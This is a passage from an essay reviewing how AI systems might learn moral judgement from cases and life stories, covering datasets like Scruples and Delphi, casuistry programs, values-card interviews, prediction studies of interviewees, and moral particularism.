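The classifier reads one sentence at a time, without the pictures, what happened just before, or the panel in which the other character handles the same situation differently. It therefore processes the two characters' actions as unrelated sentences, without the contrast that a child learns from. The researchers proposed using the classifier as a starting assumption that would make learning from demonstrations easier, and they warned that anyone could reverse its labels to train a system towards bad behaviour. General-purpose language models have since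 made special classifiers for such simple sentences largely unnecessary.

### One forum post

Children's strips leave no doubt about who is in the wrong. People on the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?" (AITA) describe situations in which this is exactly the question, and ask strangers to decide. Here is an invented post:

> AITA for telling the buyer about my dad's car?
>
> My dad (71) is selling his car because he can't drive any more and we need the money for his carers. I was there on Sunday when a guy came to look at it. He had a baby seat with him. Dad told him it had never been in an accident, then went in to find the keys, and the guy asked me if it had. It was hit in 2019. The garage said the frame was fine but I never really believed them. I told him. He left and dad has barely spoken to me since. My sister says I should have gone in and talked to dad first, and she's probably right.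 I keep telling people it was because of the baby seat but I was also just sick of covering for him.

*Scruples*, which Lourie, Le Bras and Choi published in 2021, collects about 32,000 real anecdotes from this forum, along with about 625,000 judgements from its readers. A reader can blame the writer, the other person, everyone or no one, or ask for more information. The dataset keeps the whole post and the number of votes for each answer, and a model learns to predict how the votes will be split. This is better than a single verdict because it distinguishes a post that divides readers evenly from one on which they agree. But the dataset leaves out the comments in which readers usually explain their votes. If half of them forgive the daughter because of the baby and half because her father lied first, the dataset records the same vote for both groups.

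For a second part of *Scruples*, the researchers took only the act named in each post's title and paired it with an act from another post. Paid workers marked the less ethical of the two. Social Chemistry 101, a 2020 dataset by Forbes, Hwang and colleagues, also uses short descriptions, many of them titles of forum posts. Workers wrote rules of thumb about each one, such as "It is rude to run a blender at 5 a.m." They also split each rule into an act and a judgement, and added labels such as how many people would agree with it.

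By this stage the post has become "telling the buyer about my dad's car". A worker might write "You should be honest when you sell a car" or "You shouldn't interfere in your father's business". Both rules are sensible, but the post no longer mentions the accident, the baby seat or the father's lie, which a reader would need to know about to choose between them.

### Delphi

Delphi, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, learned moral judgements from short descriptions like these on a much larger scale. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021), the first paper about it, introduced the Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of 1.7 million judgements by crowdworkers. The researchers took the judgements unchanged from existing datasets, about 1.5 million of them from Social Chemistry 101. They used fixed templates to turn each item into a question and an answer, then trained a language model with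 11 billion parameters to produce the answer. A user types in a situation and gets back yes or no, or a short phrase such as "it's rude".

In the later journal version, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) compare the approach to a 1951 proposal by the philosopher John Rawls, who suggested putting many moral situations to many people and looking for patterns in their judgements. Jiang and colleagues argue that learning from many people's examples leaves less room for the researchers' own values than a list of principles would, although they admit that they could not avoid value choices altogether.

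Delphi's answers matched the crowdworkers' on 92.8 per cent of the situations held back from training. GPT-4's matched on 79.5 per cent, but it had not trained on the Norm Bank and dates from 2023, so this result doesn't show how current models would do. A version of Delphi trained on only a thousandth of the data reached 86.9 per cent. Most of Delphi's ability therefore probably came from the underlying language model, which had trained on a great deal of text about people before it was given any verdicts.

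Delphi was good at adjusting to added details. It judged killing a bear wrong, killing one to save a child acceptable, and killing one to please a child wrong. Jiang and colleagues wrote 259 situations of this kind. When they added a detail to a simple situation, Delphi's judgement always moved in the same direction as people's, and it moved by the right amount 74.5 per cent of the time. They also found that a training set containing some phrases with context, such as "speaking loudly in a library", gave 89.7 per cent accuracy, compared with 87.1 per cent for a set of bare acts seven times as large. Context therefore helps a lot, and the titles in Social Chemistry 101 contain very little of it.

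Some of Delphi's failures were serious. Jiang and colleagues combined 213 descriptions of people with 38 human rights and asked Delphi about each pair. It rejected the right in 1.3 per cent of cases overall, and in about 6 per cent when the description concerned wealth or class, such as poor or homeless people. When the researchers wrote that people "should have" the right, the overall figure fell to 0.2 per cent. This suggests Delphi's answers partly reflected how the world treats poor people. Delphi also called eating with the left hand in India normal, although many people there consider it unclean.

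Visitors to Delphi's public website soon got other bad answers, including racist, sexist and pro-genocide ones. Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* reports that Delphi rated spending 15 million dollars on Christmas presents for one's children as okay, and as wasteful only at 15 billion. The institute added a disclaimer within days, and later required users to accept terms before asking anything.

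*A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), a reply to the first paper, makes the more basic objection that a representative sample of moral judgements would help to describe what people think but would not establish what is right. It argues that Delphi's makers claim only to describe moral judgements, yet are building a machine that judges new cases. Jiang and colleagues answer that they release the Norm Bank as a record of particular people's judgements without endorsing them. That is a fair defence of the dataset, but it doesn't cover using Delphi's predictions of what crowdworkers would say to control what a machine does. Other researchers have used Delphi to steer agents away from harmful actions in a text game, and Jiang and colleagues themselves used it to pick the most morally positive sentences for computer-written stories.

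Jiang and colleagues tried two repairs. They collected new crowd judgements on questions that the public demo had got wrong, and training on these cut the 1.3 per cent error rate to 0.7 per cent. Although the project had begun by avoiding written principles, they also combined Delphi with ten written moral rules. To judge "mass genocide in order to achieve a greater good", the combined system collects Delphi's judgements of the whole phrase, its parts and some rewordings. It then adds what rules such as "do not kill" imply and looks for the verdict that causes the fewest contradictions.

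Developers of current chatbots mostly rely on general training with demonstrations, preference labels and written principles, and collections of verdicts are now one data source among many. Zeng and Mai (2026), in *A Unified Moral-Value Dataset for Instruction Tuning*, merged Social Chemistry 101 with two other datasets into 421,662 examples. The sources used different ethical frameworks, so Zeng and Mai trained a model to fill in the missing ratings. On one framework, which has a scale from 0 to 4, the model's rating was exactly right only 54 per cent of the time, though it was nearly always within one point. In the merged dataset, the car post would appear as a one-line description of an act, possibly with the model's guess at how much the act has to do with loyalty.

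Zeng and Mai fine-tuned a small language model on different mixtures of moral and general data, then tested whether its chosen actions matched its stated values. The score was 0.849 with no moral data, 0.852 when moral data made up 10 per cent of the mixture, and 0.838 at 70 per cent. These differences are tiny, and each mixture had only one training run. A model trained only on moral data couldn't answer in the required format.

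### Cases as precedents

Medical ethicists and judges keep old cases and reason from them directly. Jonsen and Toulmin defended this practice in *The Abuse of Casuistry* (1988). Both had worked with an American commission on the ethics of medical research in the 1970s and noticed that its members often agreed about particular cases while disagreeing about the principles behind them. A casuist starts from a paradigm, a case so clear that hardly anyone disputes it, and compares a harder case with it. For the car, one paradigm might be a dealer who hides faulty brakes from a customer. The casuist would then ask how much it matters that the daughter isn't the seller and that a garage had told the family the frame was sound.

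In the 1990s Bruce McLaren and Kevin Ashley built Truth-Teller, a program that compares two cases in which someone must decide whether to tell the truth. A person enters each case by hand as a set of relationships, possible actions and reasons. The program then writes a short comparison showing which reasons the cases share and which apply to only one. For the cases of the nurse and the car, it could point out that both women faced a direct question and that in each case a relative wanted the truth withheld. It could also contrast a patient asking about her own life with a stranger asking about a purchase.

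McLaren's later program SIROCCO used decisions by an ethics board for American engineers. The user lists the events of a new case in order, using a restricted language. The program looks for past cases with similar events and returns the most relevant ones, along with the parts of the professional code that seem to apply. Neither program gives a verdict, because McLaren intended them to help people think. They preserve much more structure than a one-line title does, but a person has to do the hardest part, reading the story and deciding what matters in it. Anything the program's vocabulary can't express is lost, which would probably include a remark like "I was also just sick of covering for him" unless the vocabulary covered resentment.

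Language models can now read the story, which makes the idea practical on a larger scale. *Case Repositories*, a 2023 proposal by Feng and colleagues, starts with questions that people might ask an AI system in some field. Experts in that field say which details would change the right answer. A language model then varies those details to produce cases that nobody has yet asked about, and members of the public judge and improve them. The cases can later serve as precedents for an AI system, which might be shown the most similar ones before it answers. *Case Law Grounding*, from the same year, similarly has both people and models make decisions by consulting a community's earlier decisions instead of its written rules.

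The daughter's post would become a question such as "Should I tell a buyer about an accident if my father has denied it?" Experts might pick out the seriousness of the damage, whether the buyer asked, and whether the father could still correct himself. The model would write versions with a scratched door, or with a buyer who never asks, and people would judge each one. The sister's suggestion would become a version in which the daughter goes inside first. This improves on votes on a single post, which can't show whether the baby seat made any difference.

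But most of the resulting cases never happened, so people judge them without knowing how the buyer reacted or whether the father forgave his daughter, and with nothing at stake. A system that looks up precedents also needs some measure of similarity, and one based on wording may match the car case with other stories about cars when the useful comparison is with the nurse's case. Philosophers also disagree about whether anyone can generalise from cases without relying on principles.

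### Interviews as values

The interviews by Klingefjord and colleagues also begin with a concrete situation, but they end with a description of what the participant cares about. A chatbot keeps asking what the participant would pay attention to, often drawing on their own experience. It then writes a "values card" with a title and a short list of things to look for, and the participant can correct it.

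If the daughter took part, her card might be titled "Being straight with people who can't check", and its list might include risks the other person can't see and questions asked in trust. Her sister's card might be titled "Letting a parent keep his dignity" and include chances to raise a problem in private.

A language model merges cards that describe the same value. It then writes short stories in which a person in a given situation moves from one value to another, and participants judge whether the person has become wiser. One story might describe a woman who used to blurt out the truth and has learned to give her father a chance to tell it himself. If enough participants agree, the system draws an arrow from the first value to the second for that kind of situation, and the network of these arrows is the moral graph. To find out what an AI system should attend to in a situation, one looks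 for the values the arrows lead to.

The participants worked on three deliberately divisive questions, including the one about abortion. Klingefjord and colleagues report that 89 per cent thought the final graph fair, even if their own value had not come out as the wisest. They also found that values from people with relevant experience, such as women who had sought advice about abortion, often rose to the top, although nobody had told the system to give them extra weight. This is encouraging because a simple vote would have given these women no more influence than anyone else. Still, judging a short story about someone becoming wiser is easier than living with the decision, and a well-told story might persuade people to accept a poor value.

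A values card doesn't record what the daughter did or whether she was right. It also leaves out some motives, because a value is defined as something a person cherishes. The daughter suspected that she acted partly because she was sick of covering for her father, which isn't something she cherished. A developer trying to explain her behaviour would want to know about that motive. For guiding an AI system, however, the omission may be an advantage, since a system should probably learn her concern for the baby and ignore her irritation.

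| What a researcher makes of the post | What remains | What disappears |
|---|---|---|
| An anecdote with votes | The full text, and how readers divided | The readers' reasons |
| A one-line act with a rule or verdict | "Telling the buyer about my dad's car", and a general rule about honesty or family | The accident, the baby seat, the father's lie, her motives |
| A precedent with variations | The facts that affect the verdict, and how changing them alters it | Her mixed motives, what happened afterwards |
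| A values card | What she looks out for when a stranger relies on her | The act, the verdict, her irritation |

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman later wrote *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) with a larger group. It argues that institutions as well as AI systems need richer descriptions of value than preferences. The paper is mainly an argument, and it remains an open question how much better a model behaves after training on a moral graph.

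### Who writes, and for whom

Every corpus of cases leaves out people who had no reason to write. Someone posts on "Am I the Asshole?" because a quarrel has left them in doubt, or because they expect readers to side with them. Those readers are strangers who hear only the writer's side, with the facts the writer chose to include. The father in the car post might have said that his daughter cost him his care money over a repair that a garage had approved.

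Posts about quarrels also give a distorted picture of what usually happens. Suppose 10,000 people pretend to like a present, ten are found out and have a row about it, and five of those ten write a post. A learner that counted outcomes in the posts would conclude that this lie always ends badly, when it went unnoticed 99.9 per cent of the time. The learner could still get a good deal from the posts about why people are hurt when they discover the lie, though not about how often they discover it.

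Professional collections have a similar bias. Ethics boards hear cases that someone has disputed, so an archive of their decisions contains little about routine good conduct, such as an engineer checking a calculation twice. Storytellers also leave out what they expect people to know. The nurse doesn't mention knocking on the door, closing the curtain or sitting down before giving bad news, though she may have done all three. For this reason, the Goofus and Gallant study used a children's comic, whose readers are still learning not to cut in line or read other people's letters.

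Researchers can ask people directly for ordinary stories, which is how Quixote's training stories were collected. But few of the workers who wrote about bank robberies can have been in one, so they presumably described robberies they had seen in films. This problem would be smaller for something most people have done, such as collecting a prescription.

The people who supply the verdicts also matter. Jiang and colleagues describe the Norm Bank's crowdworkers as mainly educated, white and American. A worker in another country might judge the daughter more harshly for contradicting her father in front of a stranger. The Norm Bank has 1.7 million judgements, but adding more from the same sort of people would not reveal that difference.

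### The moral of the story

Developers can now have a language model read thousands of accounts and write down the moral of each. Wu and Piper (2026), in *Lessons Without Borders?*, tested how closely a model's morals match the ones people write. They took plot summaries of 14 novels, each from a country with a different main language, and translated every summary into all 14 languages. Three people read each version and wrote a moral for it, which produced 588 morals. They discarded about 12 per cent of the human answers for looking too much like a model's work, and collected replacements. They then asked several language models to write morals in the role of a native speaker from each country.

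A story can support different lessons. Wu and Piper give the example of the fable in which a hard-working ant refuses to share its food with a grasshopper. One reader may conclude that hard work pays off, and another that those who have plenty should share.

Wu and Piper measured how similar the morals were in meaning. Morals written by GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 were closer to a typical person's than those written by another person from the same country. But the models' morals varied much less across languages than people's did. For one novel, GPT-4o used the word "justice" in 12 of 14 languages. The models also leaned towards common values such as security and benevolence, and wrote less often about power, achievement or pleasure. However, language models assigned these categories and may share the bias.

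Most of the variety among people came from individuals, and culture explains only a little of it. Two people writing in the same language produced only slightly more similar morals than two people writing in different languages, and the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. So it is not surprising that one model answering 14 times repeats itself more than 14 groups of people do. A single human author who tried to imagine 14 nationalities might do the same. GPT-4o was also an old model by 2026, and newer ones may be more varied. But developers who use one model to interpret everybody's stories will run into this repetition whatever its cause.

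People may not notice the loss, because they like what the models write. In a separate survey with more than 2,100 comparisons, Wu and Piper asked readers in all 14 languages to choose between two morals. Readers slightly preferred human morals from their own culture to those from elsewhere, but they consistently preferred GPT-4o's morals to human ones of either kind. This makes the approval ratings for the moral graph harder to interpret. When the daughter agrees that the card a chatbot wrote about her describes her well, she may be recognising her own values, or she may just think it is better written than anything she would have produced herself.

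## Life stories: how they are made and what they predict

The nurse's account of one Wednesday doesn't show whether she is usually frank with patients, or how she came to think she should be. The story of her whole life might, but she would tell it to a stranger in a couple of hours, decades after some of the events, and would have to leave almost everything out.

### How a life becomes a story

The American psychologist Dan McAdams devised the best-known way of collecting such stories, a life-story interview that takes about two hours. The interviewer asks the person to imagine their life as a book and outline its chapters, then asks for particular scenes, including a high point, a low point and a turning point. For each scene, the person describes what happened, what they thought and felt, and why it matters to who they are now. Later questions cover the next chapter, the greatest challenge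 of the person's life, and their religious, ethical and political beliefs. At the end, the person looks for a theme that runs through the whole story.

McAdams uses the term narrative identity for the story that a person tells about their own life and keeps revising. It connects a remembered past to an imagined future and gives the life some unity and purpose. He distinguishes it from traits, such as being outgoing, and from a person's current goals and values. Two nurses may be equally conscientious and committed to honesty, yet explain quite differently how they became that way. The interview collects these explanations, which need not be historically accurate.

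The nurse might describe this turning point (the passage is invented):

> My mother died when I was nineteen. My aunts had known for months and none of them told me, so I went back to college on the Sunday and she died on the Thursday. I was angry about it for years. But it's why I became a nurse, and it's why I tell people the truth. I don't think I'd be much good at this job if it hadn't happened.

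Suppose the nurse's sister remembers that the nurse had applied for training the year before their mother fell ill. The nurse isn't lying. In hindsight, her mother's death looks like the reason she became a nurse. She also leaves out the man on the ward whom she told to wait for the doctor, because he doesn't fit a story about learning to tell the truth.

The shape of the story comes partly from other stories the teller has heard. McAdams calls a scene that goes from bad to good a redemption sequence, and one that goes from good to bad a contamination sequence. In *The Redemptive Self* (2006), he argued that redemption is a favourite plot of American adults who care strongly about the next generation. He linked it to the stories of religious conversion, escape from slavery, rising from poverty and recovery from addiction that Americans hear all their lives. Someone brought up on other stories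 might have presented the same death as a lesson in why families protect their young.

The nurse probably does dislike keeping information from people, but her explanation of where that dislike came from may be false. The suggestion that suffering made her better comes in large part from the story's plot. Many narrators use that plot, so it would appear often in a training set of thousands of life stories.

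Hindsight also weakens the test in which a model reads the first half of an autobiography and predicts the rest, because the author wrote the first half knowing what happened later. A model could do well by working out where the story is heading, as readers of novels do, and still be bad at predicting what the author would do next week.

### Misremembering one's own conduct

People may also misremember the events themselves in ways that flatter them. Carlson, Maréchal and colleagues (2020), in *Motivated misremembering of selfish decisions*, tested this in five experiments, recruiting 3,190 people and analysing 2,235 after exclusions. Each participant divided money with five different anonymous partners in turn, choosing what percentage to give each one. After a short numeracy test, the researchers unexpectedly asked participants how much they had given on average, and offered to pay for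 accuracy. In every experiment but the first, participants had also said in advance what share would be fair.

In the three experiments where people said what was fair and then freely chose how much to give, roughly a quarter to a third gave less than their own standard. On average, these people remembered giving more than they had. The bias was modest, at 0.54, 0.30 and 0.40 standard deviations, and in one experiment only 64 of the 143 people who fell short of their standard misremembered the amount at all. People who met their standard showed no such bias, even when the standard was low and they had given little.

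People who gave more than they thought necessary did not remember giving less than they had. They should have, if people who had forgotten the figures were innocently guessing that they had probably been as fair as usual.

The last experiment tested the motive more directly. The researchers told 579 people how much to transfer, using the amounts that participants in the previous experiment had chosen. Among those who had to give less than they thought fair, only those who felt responsible anyway showed a bias. Carlson and colleagues conclude that people misremember to protect their moral view of themselves, though they note that those who felt responsible may have differed from the rest in other ways. Some participants might also have lied, but lying would have cost them money, and they knew the researchers could check.

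These were small sums, recalled minutes later. A person may remember a serious wrong vividly for decades, so the size of the bias in life stories could be quite different. The direction of the bias matters most to a learner. If people remember their conduct as closer to their own standards than it was, their stories can be a fair guide to what they think is right and still overstate how often they do it. Collecting more stories won't cancel the error, because it is mostly in the same direction.

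### Does a life have to be a story?

An interviewer who asks for chapters and a theme assumes that a life has them. The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre defended something like this in *After Virtue* (1981), where he argued that explaining an act means placing it in a story. A man digging in his garden may be gardening, taking exercise, preparing for winter or pleasing his wife, and we can't tell which just by watching him. We have to know which of these aims matters to him, and whether he would still dig if it stopped pleasing his wife. These aims make sense only against a background with its own history, such as a marriage or a household that grows its own food.

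MacIntyre then extends the argument to a whole life. He thinks that asking what is good for someone means asking how she might best live out her story and complete it, and that a virtue such as honesty has to be understood by its part in that. He also thinks that people are answerable for their pasts, because others can always ask them to explain how what they did then fits with what they do now. He argues that people live their stories before they tell them, in reply to the objection that people impose stories on events afterwards.

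Galen Strawson's reply, *Against Narrativity* (2004), distinguishes the claim that people naturally experience their lives as stories from the claim that they ought to because a good life requires it, and rejects both. He describes himself as "Episodic", meaning that he knows he has a past but has little sense that the self he is now was there in it. Such a person can be loyal, responsible and a good friend. The past may shape her without her remembering it, as years of practice shape a pianist's playing even if she can't recall a single session. Strawson also suspects that people who keep retelling their lives drift further from the truth about themselves, which fits the results of the money experiments.

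If MacIntyre meant only that people act with plans and backgrounds in mind, Strawson would call the claim trivial, since making coffee would then count as a narrative. Even so, it matters for value learning, because a few sentences of background can distinguish between motives that are all consistent with the ward's log. The larger claim, that her values make sense only within one story of her whole life, is much harder to defend. Strawson's evidence for people like himself comes mostly from introspection and literature, so it doesn't show how common they are, but a few clear cases are enough to cast doubt on a claim about everyone.

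An Episodic person will probably still answer the interview questions, which creates a practical difficulty for anyone collecting data. If asked to divide her life into chapters, she will come up with some, and nobody reading the transcript could tell that she made them up during the interview.

### What two hours of talk can predict

The philosophical dispute does not settle whether life stories contain useful information about the people who tell them. The largest test so far is Park, Zou and colleagues' *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024, substantially revised in 2026). An AI interviewer spoke with 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. It followed an existing set of questions, which includes "Tell me the story of your life" but also covers work, family, experiences of arrest and views on society. The participants then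 answered survey questions about religion, politics, family and trust in institutions, filled in a personality questionnaire, and played five games for real money. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

The researchers gave a language model, Claude Opus 5.5, different kinds of information about each person and asked it to answer survey questions as that person would. With only demographic facts, such as age, race and political leaning, it matched 60.4 per cent of the answers, barely more than the 59.3 per cent it would have matched by always choosing the most common answer. It did no better with a short self-description written by the participant. With the interview, it matched 69.4 per cent, and with both the interview and the person's other survey answers, it matched 72.8 per cent. The participants repeated 79.5 per cent of their own answers two weeks later.

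The 2024 version of the paper became known for a figure of 85 per cent, which is the model's accuracy divided by people's own consistency when retested. This ratio can mislead, because giving everyone the most common answer would score about 75 per cent on the same scale, by the 2026 numbers. A more informative result is that the interview closed half of the gap in accuracy between the most common answer and the person's own retest. This is a real gain, and the researchers had removed 27 survey questions that closely resembled interview questions. Three of the researchers have since co-founded a company that develops such simulations, though they designed the study and collected the data before that.

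The gain seems to come mainly from the facts in the life story, with little added by its chapters and turning points. When Park and colleagues replaced each transcript with a bullet-point summary of the facts, accuracy fell only from 69.4 to 68.7 per cent. When they deleted a random 80 per cent of each transcript, it was still 67.1 per cent. They estimate that the interviews contain direct answers to about one survey question in ten and give some basis for inferring the answers to about four in ten. For example, a participant who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work.

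In the games, by contrast, the two-hour interviews didn't improve the model's predictions. Participants divided money with a stranger, chose whether to trust or cooperate with one, and decided how much to put into a common pot. The average distance between predicted and actual choices, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.27 with demographic facts, 0.28 with the interview, and 0.29 with the interview and surveys combined. Predicting the average choice for everyone gave 0.28. People's own retest gave 0.21, so their choices were somewhat stable. The model tended to predict that people would act more like calculating money-maximisers than they did. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may show how people understand themselves and what values they express, without showing how these turn into behaviour when money or reputation is involved.

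### Twenty-five dilemmas

In *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You*, Su, Liu and Hu (2026) looked directly at decisions about values. Forty-six adults typed answers to an AI interviewer for about an hour. The interviewer asked each person ten open questions on fixed topics, including fears, conflicts between values, and the story and meaning of their life (a topic taken from McAdams's work). It then asked three to five follow-up questions based on what the person had written. Afterwards, the participants answered 25 dilemmas with no correct answer, such as how to respond to a friend who keeps cancelling, or whether to follow a legal rule that may lead to a bad outcome.

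GPT-5 predicted the interviewees' answers correctly 40.0 per cent of the time when given the full interview, and 39.2 per cent of the time with no information about the person. Predicting the majority's answer for everyone was right 40.7 per cent of the time. The study is small, but its margins of error allow for a gain of at most about four percentage points from adding the full interview.

| What the prediction used | Survey answers matched (Park and colleagues) | Error in the money games (Park and colleagues) | Dilemma answers matched (Su and colleagues) |
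|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, nothing about the person | not reported | not reported | 39.2% |
| Other people's most common answer (in the games, the average choice) | 59.3% | 0.28 | 40.7% |
| Language model, demographic facts | 60.4% | 0.27 | not tested |
| Language model, interview | 69.4% | 0.28 | 40.0% |
| Language model, interview and surveys | 72.8% | 0.29 | not tested |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% | 0.21 | not tested |

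A wrong prediction could mean that the interview lacked the necessary information or that the model missed it. Su and colleagues used two audits to find out which. In the first, another language model reviewed all 453 wrong predictions on the multiple-choice dilemmas, reading the transcript, the person's real answer, and GPT-5's prediction and reasoning. It first looked for any passage that would lead a careful reader to favour one option over the others. In 85 per cent of cases it found none. In the remaining 15 per cent it found a passage that GPT-5 had overlooked, failed to connect with another, or drawn the wrong conclusion from. When GPT-5 drew the wrong conclusion, it tended to expect people to follow rules, keep the peace and honour every obligation, when they had been more pragmatic. For example, it predicted that someone would talk things over with the unreliable friend when the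 person had chosen to pull back.

An auditor who knows which option a person chose may see evidence for it that isn't there, or miss evidence for the other options. The second audit therefore gave the auditing model only the transcripts and the questions. It covered all 782 pairs of a person and a multiple-choice dilemma. The model found relevant evidence for 52 per cent of the pairs, but most of it was weak, and only nine pairs had an explicit statement about the kind of situation in the dilemma. Where there was evidence, the option it favoured matched the person's choice 35 per cent of the time. Predicting the majority's answer would have been right in 48 per cent of the same cases.

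The interviews' follow-up questions did help GPT-5 name a person's Myers-Briggs type, a popular though crude personality label. Its success rate with two guesses rose from 33 to 54 per cent. Su and colleagues conclude that such interviews reveal traits but not "decision policies", meaning how a person settles particular trade-offs.

Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. A language model produced the audit labels, and no human checked them. A second model largely agreed with the first, but both may make the same mistakes. Most participants were in their twenties, and the dilemmas were hypothetical. More seriously, participants answered each dilemma only once, so nobody knows how accurate even a perfect predictor could have been. Five pairs of questions posed the same trade-off in different situations, for example whether to put local or global needs first. People took the same stance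 on both questions only 33 per cent of the time. They may have been responding sensibly to differences between the two situations. But if many of their answers were close to arbitrary, no interview could have predicted them, and the interviews would be less to blame than the audits suggest.

### Why the two results fit together

One study found that interviews help prediction a good deal and the other found that they don't help at all, but the studies tried to predict different things. A person's religion, job and politics come up in two hours of talk, and they have a lot to do with how she answers survey questions on those subjects. How she would choose between keeping a promise and helping a stranger in need rarely comes up, and knowing her religion isn't enough to predict it. The money games support this reading, because the same interviews that had improved the survey predictions didn't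 help predict how people played.

The length of the interview is unlikely to explain the difference. In the larger study, removing most of each transcript reduced accuracy only slightly, and in the smaller one, people with longer transcripts were no easier to predict. The difference could still come from participants speaking in one study and typing in the other, or from the use of different models to make the predictions. An experiment that gave the same people both a retest and a set of moral dilemmas, which neither study did, could settle much of the question.

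Research on "digital twins", language models set up to imitate particular people, supports the same conclusion. For *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) built twins from people's answers to more than 500 survey questions and compared them with the same people in 19 new studies. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the twins' average accuracy was 0.748. Twins that knew only 14 demographic facts scored 0.746, and a model that knew nothing about the person scored 0.734. This measure hardly distinguishes between people, so Peng and colleagues also checked whether people who gave higher answers to a question had twins that did the same. The average correlation was 0.20, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Demographic facts alone gave 0.145, so the extra information helped on this measure, but not by much.

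Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, explain where the missing information is. They divide a person's answer to a question into parts:

answer = average answer + general tendency + view of this question + noise

As an invented example, suppose people rate the statement "Dying patients should always hear the truth" at 70 out of 100 on average, and the nurse rates it at 90. She might be 2 points above average because she tends to agree with things, 12 because of what she thinks about this question, and 6 for no lasting reason (noise). Researchers can estimate how large these parts usually are by asking the same people the same questions twice. One of the study's four datasets included such repeated answers. In that dataset, people's general tendencies made up 6 per cent of the variation around the average answers, their stable views of particular questions 55 per cent, and noise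 39 per cent.

The language model captured only about a tenth of that last and largest part, while a person's own earlier answer to the same question captured 58 per cent. In all four datasets, predicting the average answer was more accurate than using the model. Ahn and colleagues suggest that a description of a person can help predict an answer only if it contains something relevant to the question. The model did far better on questions about which policies people supported than on the rest, though they can't tell whether the descriptions lacked the information or the model failed to use it. There are signs of both. Using the same records, an ordinary statistical method predicted people's departures from the average better than the language model did, but it had also learned from other participants' answers to each question.

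This may explain one of the more hopeful results, from a 2025 paper by Younghun Lee and Dan Goldwasser. Their method, SOLAR, predicted individuals' moral judgements from their social media writing by looking for conflicts between values in their comments. Su and colleagues cite the paper as evidence that years of a person's own comments are a better basis for prediction than a constructed profile. People who comment online are often reacting to somebody's particular situation, so a long record of their comments is closer to a set of earlier answers than to a life story.

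### Asking about decisions

Su and colleagues recommend short questions that resemble the decisions one wants to predict. Each would force a choice under a stated constraint, ask what the person did rather than what she believes in, and belong to a set that covers the areas of life in question. For the nurse, the life-story question "What matters most to you in your work?" might give way to these:

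- When did a relative last ask you to keep something from a patient? What did the patient already know, and what did you do?
- When did you last put off a patient who asked you a direct question? What was different about that case?
- If the son had asked you for two days, until his sister could fly in, would you have waited?

The second question would bring back the man she told to wait for the doctor. The third would change one fact, which may show what her decision depended on.

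It isn't yet clear that this works. Twenty-six of the participants had answered four fixed questions of roughly this kind, including one that asked for a principle they usually follow and a time they broke it. GPT-5 often cited these answers, but its predictions were no better with them (39.4 per cent) than with the other follow-ups (40.2 per cent). Su and colleagues think the questions need to be even closer to the target decisions. But the closer they are, the more the interview resembles the test and the less it helps with situations nobody foresaw, which is where people would most want a stand-in.

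Answers about past conduct are also subject to the memory bias. An interviewer could reduce it by asking soon after the event, or by also asking a colleague who was there. Asking for specific facts before any judgement of them may help too, since "What did you say to him?" leaves less room for a flattering answer than "Were you honest with him?" None of these studies tested whether such precautions make predictions more accurate.

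### Predicting a person and learning from one

A system that acts for a particular person has to predict that person's choices accurately. Suppose the nurse became too ill to speak, and her family asked an AI model trained on her life story whether she would want another operation. A prediction no more accurate than assuming she would choose what most people choose would be nearly worthless, and dangerous if the family took it as her own wish. Su and colleagues advise against letting a simulated person make such choices without checking with the real one. The evidence against relying on a general life interview for this use is fairly strong, despite its gaps.

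A developer who wants a model to have good values does not need to predict what the nurse will do. Her account of the dying woman could teach a model that a half-promise to a relative may conflict with answering a patient's question, and that it is worth speaking to the relative first. These lessons would be just as sound if she acted differently next time. Her regret is a poor predictor of what she will do next, especially if she tends to repeat her mistakes, but it is a good reason for a model not to copy what she did. Learning to predict a cruel man's behavior perfectly would not give a model good values.

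The memory bias can make people remember being fairer than they were. Their stories then record their conduct less accurately but express their standards better, and a developer might prefer a model to learn the standards. But these stories also hide how hard the standards were to meet, so a model that learned only from them might be of little help to someone who has just failed to meet one. Similarly, a model trained on thousands of redemption stories might assure a grieving daughter that her loss will turn out to have been for the best.

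The prediction studies scored a model's guesses about particular people. None tested whether training on those people's stories would lead the model to give better advice or behave better itself. That depends partly on whether what makes one person's decision sound also applies to someone else's case.

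## Can judgement be learned from cases without principles?

Suppose the nurse was right to tell the dying woman the truth, partly because she had asked. If a patient's question always counts in favour of an honest answer, a learner can take that lesson from the nurse's account and apply it to the next patient. But if it counts in favour on some wards and against on others, applying the same lesson could do harm. Philosophers have argued since the late 1970s about whether moral reasons in general always count the same way or can vary from case to case.

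### Reasons that change sides

Particularism is the view that sound moral judgement does not depend on general moral principles. It rests mainly on the holism of reasons, the claim that a feature which counts in favour of an act in one case may count against it, or not at all, in another. The British philosopher Jonathan Dancy made the fullest case for particularism in *Ethics Without Principles* (2004), and he summarises it in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*.

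Dancy begins with an example from outside ethics. If something looks red, that is normally a reason to believe it is red. But for someone who has just taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue, it is a reason to believe the thing is blue. The usual reason now supports a different conclusion, rather than being outweighed by a stronger reason. Reasons for action can also change with context. That an act is illegal usually counts against it, but may count in favour of it for someone protesting against an unjust law. Wiping the sweat from a man's brow is considerate, but that is no reason to do it if he is sweating because he is torturing somebody. Levine, in *Jonathan Dancy’s particularism*, repeats an example closer to the nurse's case, in which willingly telling a Gestapo agent the truth would be regrettable even if he had only asked the time.

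Dancy also separates a reason from the conditions that allow it to count. A promise gives someone a reason to do what she promised, but it might give her no reason at all if somebody forced her to make it. The absence of force is a condition for the promise to count, not a second reason to keep it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) uses the example of a funny remark to explain other ways circumstances can affect a reason. The remark's humor is a reason to make it, provided the audience will appreciate the joke. That reason is stronger if the mood is too gloomy, and may vanish if the remark is also offensive.

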